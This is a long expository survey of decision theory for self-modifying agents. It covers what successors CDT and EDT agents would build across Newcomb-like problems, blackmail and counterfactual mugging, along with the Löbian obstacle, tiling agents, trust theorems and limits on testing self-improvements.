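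Some supporters of LDT think the losses could be enormous even after an immediate handover. They argue that a large enough universe contains many agents who reason alike but can never affect one another, and that these agents are in a kind of prisoner's dilemma from the moment they exist. No successor of a CDT agent would cooperate in it except by accident, because the agents were already alike before any modification. But this is a loss only if the agent cares about what happens in those distant places and its choice has some bearing on what the others do there. Followers of CDT deny the second condition in every version of the prisoner's dilemma, so the example is unlikely to persuade them.

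### Who has the old information

Another reply is that hardly anyone will have the original code. A CDT agent can help ensure this by destroying the remaining copies, since doing so has ordinary causal effects. If the agent in Retro Blackmail learned that the researcher was about to steal its original code, and that he could not make his prediction without it, it would pay up to $100 million to have every copy erased. This is a sensible defence, but it doesn't work against anyone who has already read the code.

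The reply is weaker if prediction doesn't require the code. Soares and Fallenstein mention programmers who know an agent's inner workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a predictor who relies on the agent's genes. Committing to one box after birth doesn't affect the prediction, so CDT recommends taking both boxes at every point in the agent's life. CDT would recommend otherwise only from a standpoint before birth, where one could imagine choosing the genes.

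Cruder information may be enough. *When to take one box, when to take two* describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor achieves 80% accuracy without any advanced technology. She might use church membership, library records or even bowling scores, which happen to correlate with how people approach the problem. With the usual stakes, 80% accuracy is easily enough to make one-boxers richer on average.

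But such a predictor would probably do much worse with an agent that rewrites itself. Her records show how people with a certain background usually choose, and an agent with a new decision procedure may no longer choose like them. To exploit the successor, she has to predict what the modification will produce using only information from before it. That is harder than predicting an ordinary choice, which supports the view that few parties could exploit the successor.

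How much harder it is depends on how similar the successors of CDT agents are. If every CDT agent with similar opportunities builds much the same successor, as Yudkowsky expects, a predictor who knows only that the original followed CDT can work out that the successor will pay up or take both boxes. An agent can hide its source code more easily than the fact that it started out with the most widely accepted decision theory. If successors vary a great deal with their parents' beliefs and the programs available, the predictor needs much more detail, and the old information is less useful.

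### Whether the agent might be the simulation

The most interesting defence depends on how predictors use their old information. If a predictor forecasts an agent's choice by running a detailed simulation, the simulated agent has the same thoughts as the real one. An agent facing the boxes then can't be sure it is the real agent, so its choice may be causing the prediction.

Cooper and her co-authors work through the figures for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent gives equal credence to being real and being the simulation, and that in either case it wants the real agent to be rich. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the real box. If it is real, taking one box costs $1,000. CDT therefore favours one box:

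0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

On these stakes any credence above 1 in 1,001 that it is the simulation would be enough.

The predictor can be unreliable too. In another of their examples, she tosses a coin, simulates the agent if it lands tails, and otherwise decides at random whether to fill the box, so she is right 75% of the time. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should then give a probability of 1/4 or 1/3 to being the simulation, for the same reasons they disagree about Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about self-location. One-boxing is better either way, by about $249,000 if the probability is 1/4 and $333,000 if it is 1/3.

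The same reasoning applies to Retro Blackmail. Let c be the agent's credence that it is the researcher's simulation, deciding whether to accept the patch. Suppose it expects its other self to decline. If it is real, the virus is coming and the patch will cost it $50 million. If it is the simulation, accepting the patch convinces the researcher not to deploy the virus and saves the real agent $100 million. Accepting is better if 100c > 50(1 − c), which means c must be above 1/3. At c = 1/2, the expected gain from accepting is $25 million. If the agent expects its other self to accept, accepting is better for any c above zero, because a real agent would face no blackmail and so lose nothing by accepting, while a simulated one would still prevent the blackmail.

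The successor that CDT builds depends on how the predictor works. If she simulates the agent's whole morning from a 6am scan, including the moment it installs a successor, the agent at 7am may be the one in her simulation. It should then install a program that takes one box even in this early-scan problem. The successor will treat earlier predictions as fixed only if the parent is sure that it isn't itself being simulated in one of them.

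#### How far the reply extends

Cooper and her co-authors ask whether suitable beliefs about one's location could always bring CDT into line with the policy that looks best in advance, judging each policy by what it is evidence for. They model the connection between the agent and its environment as a function from the probability with which the agent acts to the probability that a predictor or twin will act in a certain way. They prove that if this function has a derivative everywhere, there are beliefs under which the best policy is acceptable to CDT.

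A policy is acceptable here if an agent that expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it, and more than one policy may pass this test. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora. Theodora has to decide twice, with no memory of the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Her behavior resembles Dorothea's as it would if she ran three simulations of Dorothea on each occasion and usually copied the majority. Dorothea therefore assigns probability 6/7 to being one of the six simulations and 1/7 to being the real Dorothea.

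Three policies then pass the test. Dorothea can cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy and gives her an expected payoff of 2.19. She can always defect, which gives her 2.08. Or she can cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy and gives her 1.68. CDT permits the best policy but doesn't require it, so a CDT agent that starts out expecting to defect may keep defecting.

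However, they also prove that if the function jumps from one value to another, there is a problem in which the best policy fails the test under every reasonable way of assigning beliefs. They call a way of assigning beliefs reasonable if it gives some credence to being an exact copy of oneself whenever such a copy might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

#### Selfish agents and other ways of predicting

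One of Carlsmith's objections to the defence is that it fails for agents that care only about themselves. Suppose the predictor will switch off the simulation as soon as it has chosen, and a simulated agent doesn't mind what happens to its real counterpart. With even odds of being the simulation and a 1% chance that a real box is full, one-boxing is worth $5,000 and two-boxing $5,500. A selfish agent in Retro Blackmail would have no reason to accept the patch either. Carlsmith grants that CDT can recommend one box to an agent that cares about its real counterpart. For instance, an agent whose goal is to increase the balance of a particular bank account would want the same thing whether or not it was the simulation.

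He also points out that twins can often tell themselves apart. If one has a blue hat and the other a red one, each knows which twin they are, but their choices may still be closely correlated. Cooper and colleagues recognise this difficulty, using the example of twins with different-coloured shoes, and respond by letting an agent give credence to being someone whose observations differ from its own. A twin would have to look down at her own shoes and still allow that she might be the twin wearing the other pair. This is much harder to accept than the original idea that a perfect simulation would have exactly the same experiences as the agent.

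Carlsmith still worries that a predictor may not need a simulation, if she can go by genes or by the behavior of similar people. Cooper and her co-authors suggest that the agent could identify with the prediction anyway, because it always matches the agent's act. *When to take one box, when to take two*, however, argues that near-perfect accuracy does require simulating someone's thoughts, since a choice may depend on a stray memory or a broken pencil lead. If the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts, the paper recommends taking one box, or sometimes choosing at random if the predictor runs several imperfect simulations. If the predictor goes by general categories, it recommends taking both boxes and, for similar reasons, defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

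That analysis also assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a person would be conscious. If it would not be, someone who knows she is conscious can rule out being the simulation, and she loses that reason for taking one box. An artificial agent might not be able to tell so easily whether it is the simulation.

The researcher in Retro Blackmail can probably avoid the problem. He only has to predict whether a program will accept a patch and pay a demand, and he might be able to do that by analysing the code without running it. If he knows that the agent would refuse whenever it suspected it was in a simulation, he has a good reason to use that method and to tell the agent that he used it.

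## The successor that evidential decision theory builds

A follower of EDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem without having to bind itself, so that problem gives it no reason to build a successor, but other problems do. EDT rates an act by what it is evidence for, and the same act can be strong evidence when the agent chooses it on the spot but no evidence when the agent commits to it in advance.

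### Newcomb's Soda

Yudkowsky devised Newcomb's Soda as a mirror image of Newcomb's problem. A clinical trial gives each participant one of two sodas, with equal probability. The Chocolate Soda produces a desire for chocolate ice cream, and the Vanilla Soda produces a desire for vanilla. Because the desire is subconscious, participants can only infer which soda they drank from the ice cream they pick. Everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda gets $1,000,000 at the end, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. Among earlier participants, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk the Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the Vanilla Soda.

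For a follower of EDT standing in front of the ice cream, the figures are:

Chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

Vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

It eats chocolate. But suppose it can commit itself before it drinks the soda. A commitment made then says nothing about which soda it will get, so the chance of the million is 50% either way:

Commit to chocolate: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

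Commit to vanilla: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

Before drinking the soda, a follower of EDT that expects to eat chocolate ice cream would pay up to $1,000 to commit to vanilla. After drinking the soda, it would pay up to $799,000 to get out of that commitment, provided that its decision to get out is as closely tied to the soda as its choice of ice cream would have been. A follower of CDT prefers vanilla at both times because the choice of ice cream never affects the soda, so it has no reason to change itself for this problem.

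An evidential theorist can answer that eating vanilla gives the agent different evidence before the soda than after it, so the agent isn't contradicting itself. Yudkowsky points out that the agent gets the same payoff whether it eats vanilla because of an earlier commitment or decides to at the last second. He adds that anyone who rejects the evidential theorist's excuse should also reject the causal theorist's, which is that resolving to take one box at 7am has effects that resolving at 9am doesn't. That seems fair, but it doesn't settle whether to reject the two excuses.

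The example has a weakness. The 90% figures come from people whose choices varied with the soda they had drunk. If an agent is sure to follow EDT, and so to eat chocolate whichever soda it drank, its choice is no evidence of which soda that was. An agent that realises this expects $1,000 more from vanilla than from chocolate, even at the last moment. Arbital acknowledges a similar difficulty with a problem about petting cats, where the correlation disappears if everyone reasons in the same way.

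### Evidential Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein give an example that doesn't have this weakness. An artificial agent that trades shares has heard rumours about the head of a company it has invested in. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal, and predicts whether the agent would pay him $100 million if it received a certain message. He sends the message if there is no scandal and he predicts payment, or if there is a scandal and he predicts refusal. Otherwise he sends nothing. The message explains all of this and asks for the money, but doesn't reveal which of the two cases holds.

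Once the agent has read the message, paying means that there is no scandal, for a loss of $100 million, and refusing means that there is one, for a loss of $150 million. A follower of EDT pays. It would have judged the matter very differently before the message came:

| Policy | If there is a scandal (0.4%) | If there is no scandal (99.6%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the message | No message, loses $150 million | Message, loses $100 million | $100.2 million |
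| Refuse on receiving the message | Message, loses $150 million | No message, loses nothing | $0.6 million |

The probability of a scandal is 0.4% under both policies, because a policy adopted before the message is no evidence about the company. So the agent would pay up to $99.6 million to become an agent that refuses. If the researcher tried this on 250 occasions with the same odds, he would expect to send the message about 249 times to an agent that pays and about once to an agent that refuses.

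The change comes from reading the message. Whether the researcher sends it depends on both whether there is a scandal and what he predicts the agent will do, and these are independent before the agent reads the message. Once the agent learns that he sent it, each becomes evidence about the other, so paying becomes evidence that there is no scandal.

Some defenders of EDT say that an agent with enough self-knowledge won't try to manage the news in this way. In Newcomb's Soda, for instance, an agent that noticed its craving would learn nothing more from the ice cream it picked. Soares and Fallenstein offer Evidential Blackmail as a case that this defence doesn't cover. The correlation runs through the researcher's prediction, so the agent can't remove it by examining its own desires. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) argue that EDT does manage the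 news, but that critics were wrong to use Newcomb's problem to show it, since rival theories such as functional decision theory also take one box. Evidential Blackmail separates the theories better, because followers of CDT and LDT both refuse to pay.

### Counterfactual mugging

In a third problem, counterfactual mugging, CDT and EDT both give an agent reason to change. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if she has forecast that it would have paid on tails. (In another version, a mathematical fact that the agent hasn't worked out takes the place of the coin.)

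Before the agent knows the result, and with a predictor who is never wrong, the policies are worth:

Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse on tails: $0

Once the agent learns that the coin landed tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. Paying is no longer evidence of a prize, because the agent knows it won't get one. A follower of EDT therefore refuses, although earlier it would have spent up to $4,950 to become an agent that pays. A follower of CDT also refuses, and it would have spent the same amount if the predictor had not yet gathered her information. Parfit's Hitchhiker has the same structure. In town, a follower of EDT refuses to pay the driver the $1,000, but in the desert it would install a program that pays.

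An agent would not avoid all this just by evaluating whole policies instead of single acts. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) distinguishes two versions of EDT for agents that make a series of choices. The agent treats as evidence only its next act in the first version, and its whole policy in the second, including what it would do in situations that never arise. The paper considers whether an agent of the second kind might plan to do something very improbable if it rained, in order to make rain less likely. It would not, because the definition allows only plans that the agent would still choose to carry out, and the improbable act would usually no longer be best once it was raining. By the same reasoning, such an agent wouldn't pay after seeing tails, so it needs a successor that will keep to the plan when the plan no longer looks worthwhile.

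### What the parent knew and what it could cause

The earlier definition of a successor works for EDT if V_X is the expected utility conditional on installing a program. Son of EDT is then the program whose installation would be the best news at time t, given what the parent knows at t. Installing a program can be news about the past, so the 7am rule that describes CDT's successor doesn't apply.

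In the early-scan version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor can work out from her 6am scan which program the agent will install at 7am. Installing a program that takes one box is therefore evidence that box B is full. If the predictor is never wrong, a follower of EDT values that program at $1,000,000 and a program that takes both boxes at $1,000. In the example with one early-scan and one late-scan problem, EDT's successor collects $2,000,000, while CDT's collects $1,001,000. Cooper and colleagues judge plans by an evidential standard, which also favours taking one box when the predictor relies on the agent's genes.

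The result in Retro Blackmail is also different. A follower of EDT accepts the patch, because accepting is evidence that the researcher has foreseen its refusal to pay. It expects to lose nothing if it accepts and $100 million if it declines.

EDT's successor is limited instead by what its parent has found out. If the parent looked into box B before 7am and saw the million, no program it could install would be evidence that the box was empty, so it installs one that takes both boxes. Arbital makes this point about an EDT agent that chooses after seeing a full box. That agent takes both boxes and concludes that the predictor sometimes makes mistakes.

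CDT's successor has this limit too, because the parent also relies on its beliefs at t. If either parent already knew that the coin in a counterfactual mugging had landed tails, it would not install a program that pays. CDT also credits the installation only with what it causes. The table shows what the two successors do in several situations, assuming accurate predictors who can foresee the modification.

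| Situation when the parent modifies itself at 7am | CDT's successor | EDT's successor |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, scan at 6am, contents unknown | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
| Newcomb's problem, scan at 6am, parent has seen a full box | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes |
| Retro Blackmail, researcher has the original code | Pays | Refuses |
| Counterfactual mugging, scan at 8am, result unknown | Pays | Pays |
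| Counterfactual mugging, scan at 6am, result unknown | Refuses | Pays |
| Counterfactual mugging, scan at 8am, parent knows it was tails | Refuses | Refuses |
| Evidential Blackmail, parent has read the message | Refuses | Pays |
| Newcomb's Soda, parent has drunk an unknown soda | Eats vanilla | Eats chocolate |

The fifth row separates the two limits most clearly. At 7am the scan is over but the parent doesn't know how the coin landed. A program that pays has an expected value of -$50 under CDT, because it has no effect on the forecast, and $4,950 under EDT.

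The last row shows that the parent's choice of successor depends on more than what it knows. The parent knows no more about its soda after drinking it than before, but the soda may now be influencing what the parent installs. If so, installing a program that eats chocolate is evidence of a million dollars, and a follower of EDT that waited until after drinking the soda to modify itself has waited too long.

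Neither successor does better everywhere. CDT's successor loses to anyone who uses old information about the agent. EDT's successor pays when the Evidential Blackmail message is one its parent had already read, but it refuses all later messages about other companies, because its parent knew nothing about those when it made the change. To be paid, the researcher would have to reach the agent before it modified itself.

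### Whose correlations count

Little has been written on EDT's successor. In the most detailed treatment, *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that the successor cooperates on the basis of its parent's correlations with other agents rather than its own correlations. He sets aside cases where agents predict or observe one another and considers only correlations between agents who may be following similar procedures.

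In his example, Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and the two successors then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice can install a program that never sends anything, or an updateless version of EDT, which evaluates each choice by what it would be evidence for under Alice's original beliefs. Bob has the same two options. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will install the updateless program, and that if she installs it too, the two programs would almost certainly act alike. But she thinks her choice of program is no evidence about what Bob will install or what his program will do.

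If she installs the updateless program, it will send the money, since it calculates that sending is worth about 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 and that not sending is worth about nothing. Alice calculates differently. Let p be her credence that Bob's program will send her $10. Then:

Install the updateless program: p × $10 − $1

Install the program that never sends: p × $10

She installs the program that never sends, because the choice is hers and she isn't correlated with Bob's successor or her own, even though the two successors would have been correlated with each other. Finnveden concludes that son of EDT is not updateless EDT on the most natural reading of that phrase. He only suspects that the result generalises, and he notes that if Alice and Bob could see each other's programs, the updateless one would be much better.

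He also argues that the successor should keep looking for evidence about its parent's correlations. This qualifies the idea that the parent's knowledge at t limits what the successor does, since the successor can keep learning whom to help. Specifically, it would try to learn whose choices were evidence about its parent's choices.

Another of his examples shows why. Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice thinks her choice makes a 50-percentage-point difference to the probability that Bob makes the corresponding choice, and no difference to what Carol does. Bob thinks the same about his influence on Carol, and Carol about hers on Alice. If Alice sends money to Bob, that is evidence that Bob will send money to Carol, which doesn't help Alice. If she instead sends it to Carol, who can influence her, that is evidence that Bob will send money to Alice, who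 can influence him, so she expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Suppose that each of these influences is really either total or absent, with equal probability, and that for $0.10 Alice can find out which it is in Carol's case. If she pays to find out, and sends the money only if Carol's influence is total, her expected gain rises to $0.90. She pays the dollar only half the time, and whenever she does influence Bob, he will discover this and send her the $3. The only thing the successor must ignore is what its parent actually chose. If it took that choice as given, nobody else's choice could change the choice's probability, and the successor would have no reason to help them. Finnveden calls the general conclusion "quite wild" and says he is still puzzled by it.

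### Whether the successors converge

Soares and Fallenstein argue that agents that follow CDT or EDT and can modify themselves would get rid of much of their bad behavior, but would not by default arrive at a satisfactory way of making decisions. They work this out in detail for CDT and say only that EDT is unstable "for similar reasons". The cases above support their claim about EDT, though EDT's successor keeps different faults than CDT's does.

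This is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument that a follower of either theory, given a choice between staying as it is and imitating timeless decision theory, would choose to imitate it on a large class of problems. Both parents want a program that takes one box from a predictor whose scan comes later, eats vanilla if it has not yet drunk the soda, and refuses a blackmailer who has not yet written. On these problems their successors agree with each other and with a follower of LDT. The successors differ when each parent can write any program it likes, and so can make exceptions for old scans or for messages it has already read.

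If agents modified themselves very early, many of these exceptions would disappear, but EDT and CDT agents would still build different successors. In Finnveden's game, suppose now that Alice's choice of program is near-certain evidence that Bob will choose the same one, although neither has affected the other. If Alice follows EDT, she values a program that sends the money at about $9 and one that doesn't at nothing, so she installs the first. If she follows CDT, she installs the program that keeps its dollar, because her choice does not cause Bob's, however early she makes it.

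## Why the successor's behaviour is hard to predict

The successors of CDT and EDT have been fairly easy to work out so far, because the examples involved one or two predictors, a known timetable and a parent that could calculate the results of every program. Garrabrant's complaint that son of X is opaque is stronger when some of these conditions don't hold.

### Choosing a program and then an act

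To predict what a follower of X will do, an observer has to work out which act X rates highest. Predicting its successor's behaviour means working out which program X rates highest and then what that program does. Finding that program is usually the harder step, because a program specifies an act for every situation. The example with two Newcomb problems had four policies. With two possible acts in each situation, ten situations give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, and thirty give more than a billion.

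The parent often has less work than these numbers imply. If the agent's payoff in each situation depends only on what its program does there, a policy's value is a sum of ten terms. The parent can then settle each situation separately, which takes ten comparisons instead of 1,023. But payoffs don't always separate. In a counterfactual mugging, what the program would do on tails determines what the agent gets on heads. Someone who reads the whole program before agreeing to a deal may object to how it would treat a third party. If any payoff can depend on any part of the policy, the parent may have to compare all 1,024 policies.

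Someone who can read the installed program can run it to see what it does, but decision theorists usually have only the name "son of X" and a description of X, so they have to work out which program X would choose. Yudkowsky remarked in 2010 that he knew of no formal method for calculating how much better or worse an agent should expect to do with one decision procedure than with another. Without one, he thought, it was only possible to show formally that a theory is unstable for particular problems. He said that a CDT agent that expects Newcomb's problem prefers a version of itself with an exception for that problem to its present self, but he didn't claim that it would install that version, because it might like some third algorithm even better. Finding one program that a parent prefers to itself is enough to show that it will change, but predicting what it will become requires comparing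 that program with all the others.

### What the parent expects to meet

Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box shows how much can depend on the parent's expectations. A superintelligence presents an agent with box A, which holds $1,000, and box B, which holds $2,000. It will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent chooses by taking whichever box comes first alphabetically. The superintelligence monitors the agent's thoughts and will not accept a choice reached by weighing consequences, so the agent can't meet the demand by taking box A in order to save her.

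A human might be unable to comply, but an agent that can rewrite its own code can add an exception. Its new program maximises expected utility, except that if it faces two labelled boxes during a certain hour on a certain date, it takes the box whose label comes first alphabetically, without calculating anything. Yudkowsky thinks a rational agent would make this change, and that the change doesn't count against maximising expected utility. The problem isn't fair in his sense, because the outcome depends on how the agent reaches its decision.

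The parent wants to save its daughter whether or not the problem is fair, so fairness makes no difference to what it will install. Another superintelligence might demand reverse alphabetical order or a coin toss, and a parent that expected to meet it would write a different exception. An observer who knows only that the parent follows CDT can therefore rule out almost no successors. To predict the successor, the observer also has to know which demands the parent expects and how likely it thinks each one is.

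The parent's values can matter just as much. Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent so proud of its clear thinking that no amount of money could persuade it to think differently. This agent expects to leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000 and doesn't modify itself, even with plenty of warning.

Arbital's account of son of CDT seems to conflict with all this. On this account, the parent can install a general instruction to follow, in each situation, the policy that was best by the 7am calculation. The parent doesn't need to write in an exception for Newcomb's problem or know which Newcomb-like problems its successor will encounter, just as the author of a chess program doesn't need to know which positions will come up.

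This is right about many problems in which other parties respond only to what the program does. If the predictor will scan the agent at 8am, a program that takes one box is better by $999,000, however unlikely the parent thinks the problem is. An observer can therefore predict the successor's choice knowing only that the parent gives the problem a probability above zero.

But even if others respond only to behavior, the best act in one problem can depend on how likely another problem is. Suppose the parent has credence a that it will face the counterfactual mugging described earlier, where a program that pays on tails has an expected value of $4,950. It also has credence b that a second predictor will fine it $10,000 if its program is one that would pay in such a mugging. Then, if neither predictor has yet scanned the agent:

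Install a program that pays: a × $4,950 − b × $10,000

Install a program that refuses: $0

Paying is better only if the chance of the fine is less than 0.495 times the chance of the mugging. If the parent thinks there is a 10% chance of the mugging, it installs a program that refuses to pay if the chance of the fine exceeds 4.95%. Arbital's general instruction still gives the right result, since the successor can look up the parent's 7am beliefs and do the calculation itself, so the parent doesn't have to list future problems. An outside observer can't predict the result without knowing those beliefs, and may need the parent's entire set of probabilities.

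### A successor that reasons better than its parent

One reason to build a successor is to have it work out things that the parent can't. The parent then can't predict every choice the successor will make, because that would require working those things out itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, discuss a requirement called the Vingean Principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, a theory of trust between agents must allow for cases where one agent can't predict what another will do and relies instead on the other's general properties. For example, someone who hires a chess grandmaster to play for her can't say which moves the grandmaster will choose, but she can have good reason to expect a win.

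An obvious property for the parent to rely on is that the successor will act only on what it has proved. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found in 2013 that relying on this leads to a difficulty in logic, which they called the Löbian obstacle. In their set-up, as summarised in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), each agent has a goal and, rather than maximising expected utility, takes an action only if it can prove that the action achieves the goal. One possible action is to build another agent, so there may be a long sequence of agents, each of which had to prove that building the next would achieve the goal. Researchers call such agents "tiling agents" if the important properties of each reappear in the next, as a pattern of tiles repeats across a floor.

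#### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the parent reasons in a theory T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof that includes ordinary arithmetic. The successor will also use T, but it will have more time and so will find proofs that the parent has never seen. Before handing over control, the parent therefore wants to prove a general guarantee:

For every act b, if T proves that b achieves the goal, then b achieves the goal.

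This looks harmless, because the parent already relies on T for its own acts. But a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 prevents T from proving it, unless T is useless. For any statement φ:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if it can already prove φ. Suppose b is an act that obviously fails to achieve the goal. If T proved the general guarantee, it would prove the guarantee for b, and so, by Löb's theorem, that b achieves the goal. A theory that proves "if T proves φ, then φ" about itself for every φ can prove anything, including 0 = 1. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a contradiction. If arithmetic can prove its own consistency, it is inconsistent.

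The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then φ." We assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and reason inside T. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L. Together these give a proof of φ, so φ is true by the assumption. We have shown that if T proves L, then φ is true, which is what L states, so this reasoning is a proof of L in T. T can verify that this proof exists, so T also proves φ.

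The obstacle concerns proofs that the parent hasn't seen. If the successor shows the parent a proof, the parent can check it line by line and then has a proof of its own. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions that the parent could avoid the obstacle by forbidding the successor to act and using it only as an assistant that proves theorems. This isn't a full handover, since the parent must still approve every act. For an agent that rewrites itself, the equivalent would be a limit on which parts of its code it may change.

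The parent can also choose a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be some theory, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁. A parent that uses T₂ can trust a successor that uses T₁, which can trust one that uses T₀, but the agent that uses T₀ cannot trust another that uses T₀. A parent that uses Tₙ therefore gets n generations of successors, each able to prove less than the one before, although they were meant to be better reasoners. Logicians have found constructions that avoid this decline. *Paradoxes of rational agency* calls these constructions clever but "nonstandard" in flavor.

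The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. The same theorem makes these logics inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid this problem.

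For followers of CDT and EDT, however, the obstacle may not be serious. They compare programs by expected utility, and a parent can be 99.9% confident that its successor's conclusions are true without having proved it. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* also argues that an agent gains little by insisting on proof if its goal concerns the outside world. Such a proof must assume prior probabilities about the agent's environment, so it is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. The obstacle removes one explanation of how a parent could trust a cleverer successor, but it doesn't show that the parent can't trust it.

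#### Trust based on probabilities

Demski and colleagues explain this differently. They say that one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They apply this idea to two versions of UDT, both of which judge acts by the beliefs the agent had before it observed anything.

UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once. Suppose that self-modification can benefit the agent only through its effects on behaviour. Then every policy that includes a self-modification has an equally good alternative that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. The agent makes a single decision at the start and never has to trust a later self. A powerful agent could not realistically plan every response in one enormous calculation.

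UDT 1.0 works out each act when it is needed, which is more realistic but can leave the agent badly coordinated with itself. In one example, an agent presses a green or a red button, forgets which it pressed, learns that this is its second turn, and chooses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. Let w be its credence that it pressed red the first time. On the second turn, pressing red is worth $5 × w and pressing green is worth $10 × (1 − w), so it presses red if w is above 2/3. An agent that expects to make such mistakes has a reason to turn itself into one that follows UDT 1.1.

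The main theorem in *Understanding Trust* assumes that the agent has no such coordination problems and that each modification changes only one of its later responses. The agent doesn't know what it will do later, only that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 recommends. Suppose it could modify itself now to force a particular later act. That act can't be better than the best one available, which the agent expects its later self to find, so it has no reason to make the modification.

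The weak point is the last step, which requires the agent to value "whatever I choose later" at least as highly as the best specific act. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they concede that it comes close to violating the Vingean Principle. They present their theorems as preliminary sketches.

A later note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken this assumption. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, no modification can look more than ε better than leaving itself alone. The note also argues that if the agent makes similar choices repeatedly and learns from the results, its average error shrinks towards zero. This argument requires further assumptions, including that what the agent does in one situation is no evidence about what it does in another.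 The note suggests that an agent could do without these assumptions if it committed to exploring its options.

An average error that shrinks towards zero is less reassuring for self-modification than for most choices, because it allows occasional large errors and an agent that wrongly replaces itself may get no chance to learn from the mistake. Demski and colleagues make the related point that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because some of the consequences are always still to come.

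These results are about agents that start out updateless and don't want to change their decision theory. CDT's successor resembles them after the handover, since it also keeps to an earlier standpoint. The theorems give some reason to think it could improve its methods of reasoning and still judge its acts by the 7am standard. They don't help predict which acts those better methods will recommend.

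#### Testing the candidates

A parent that can't prove which programs are better might test them instead. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic test that always finishes can accept every improvement and reject everything else. They score a program 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that the current program scores 0. They then construct a candidate that runs the test on its own code and outputs 0 if the test accepts it or 1 if the test rejects it. In the first case the test has accepted a program that is no improvement, and in the second it has rejected one that is.

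A test that requires a proof of improvement never accepts a bad candidate, but it misses infinitely many good ones. Adding randomness doesn't help if the test must be right at least two thirds of the time on every candidate.

This candidate is contrived, and a parent that writes its own successor has no reason to write one like it. Moser and colleagues describe their theorems as worst-case results, which don't rule out self-improvement or useful tests in restricted settings. A parent that limits how many candidates it considers and how long each may run can test them all and reliably find one that improves its score within the time limit, if one exists.

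Another result is more troubling because it doesn't depend on a trick. Suppose a program has ten tasks and the test counts only answers that arrive within a time limit. The original program gets all ten right, but too slowly. Each update makes one correct answer fast enough to count but makes another wrong.

| Program | Correct within the time limit | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 |
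| After one update | 1 | 9 |
| After three updates | 3 | 7 |
| After five updates | 5 | 5 |

Every update passes the test, although each makes the program worse by the standard the parent cares about. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. An observer who knew the parent's goals but not its test would wrongly predict steady improvement. A successor is defined as the program the parent rates most highly, and a parent with limited time has to rate programs by some imperfect substitute for their real value. To predict the successor, the observer needs to know what that substitute is.

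### When other agents choose successors too

So far, only the parent has chosen a program. Now suppose that two CDT agents each install a successor at 7am, and that the successors read each other's code at 8am and play a prisoner's dilemma at 9am. As in the copied-agent game, the payoffs are 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the payoff is 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator.

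Arbital describes program equilibrium, an idea from the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz that applies to games of this kind. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz's solution to the prisoner's dilemma is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If one parent installs it, the other gets 2 by installing the same program and at most 1 by installing any other. Two copies of the program are therefore in equilibrium, and both players cooperate.

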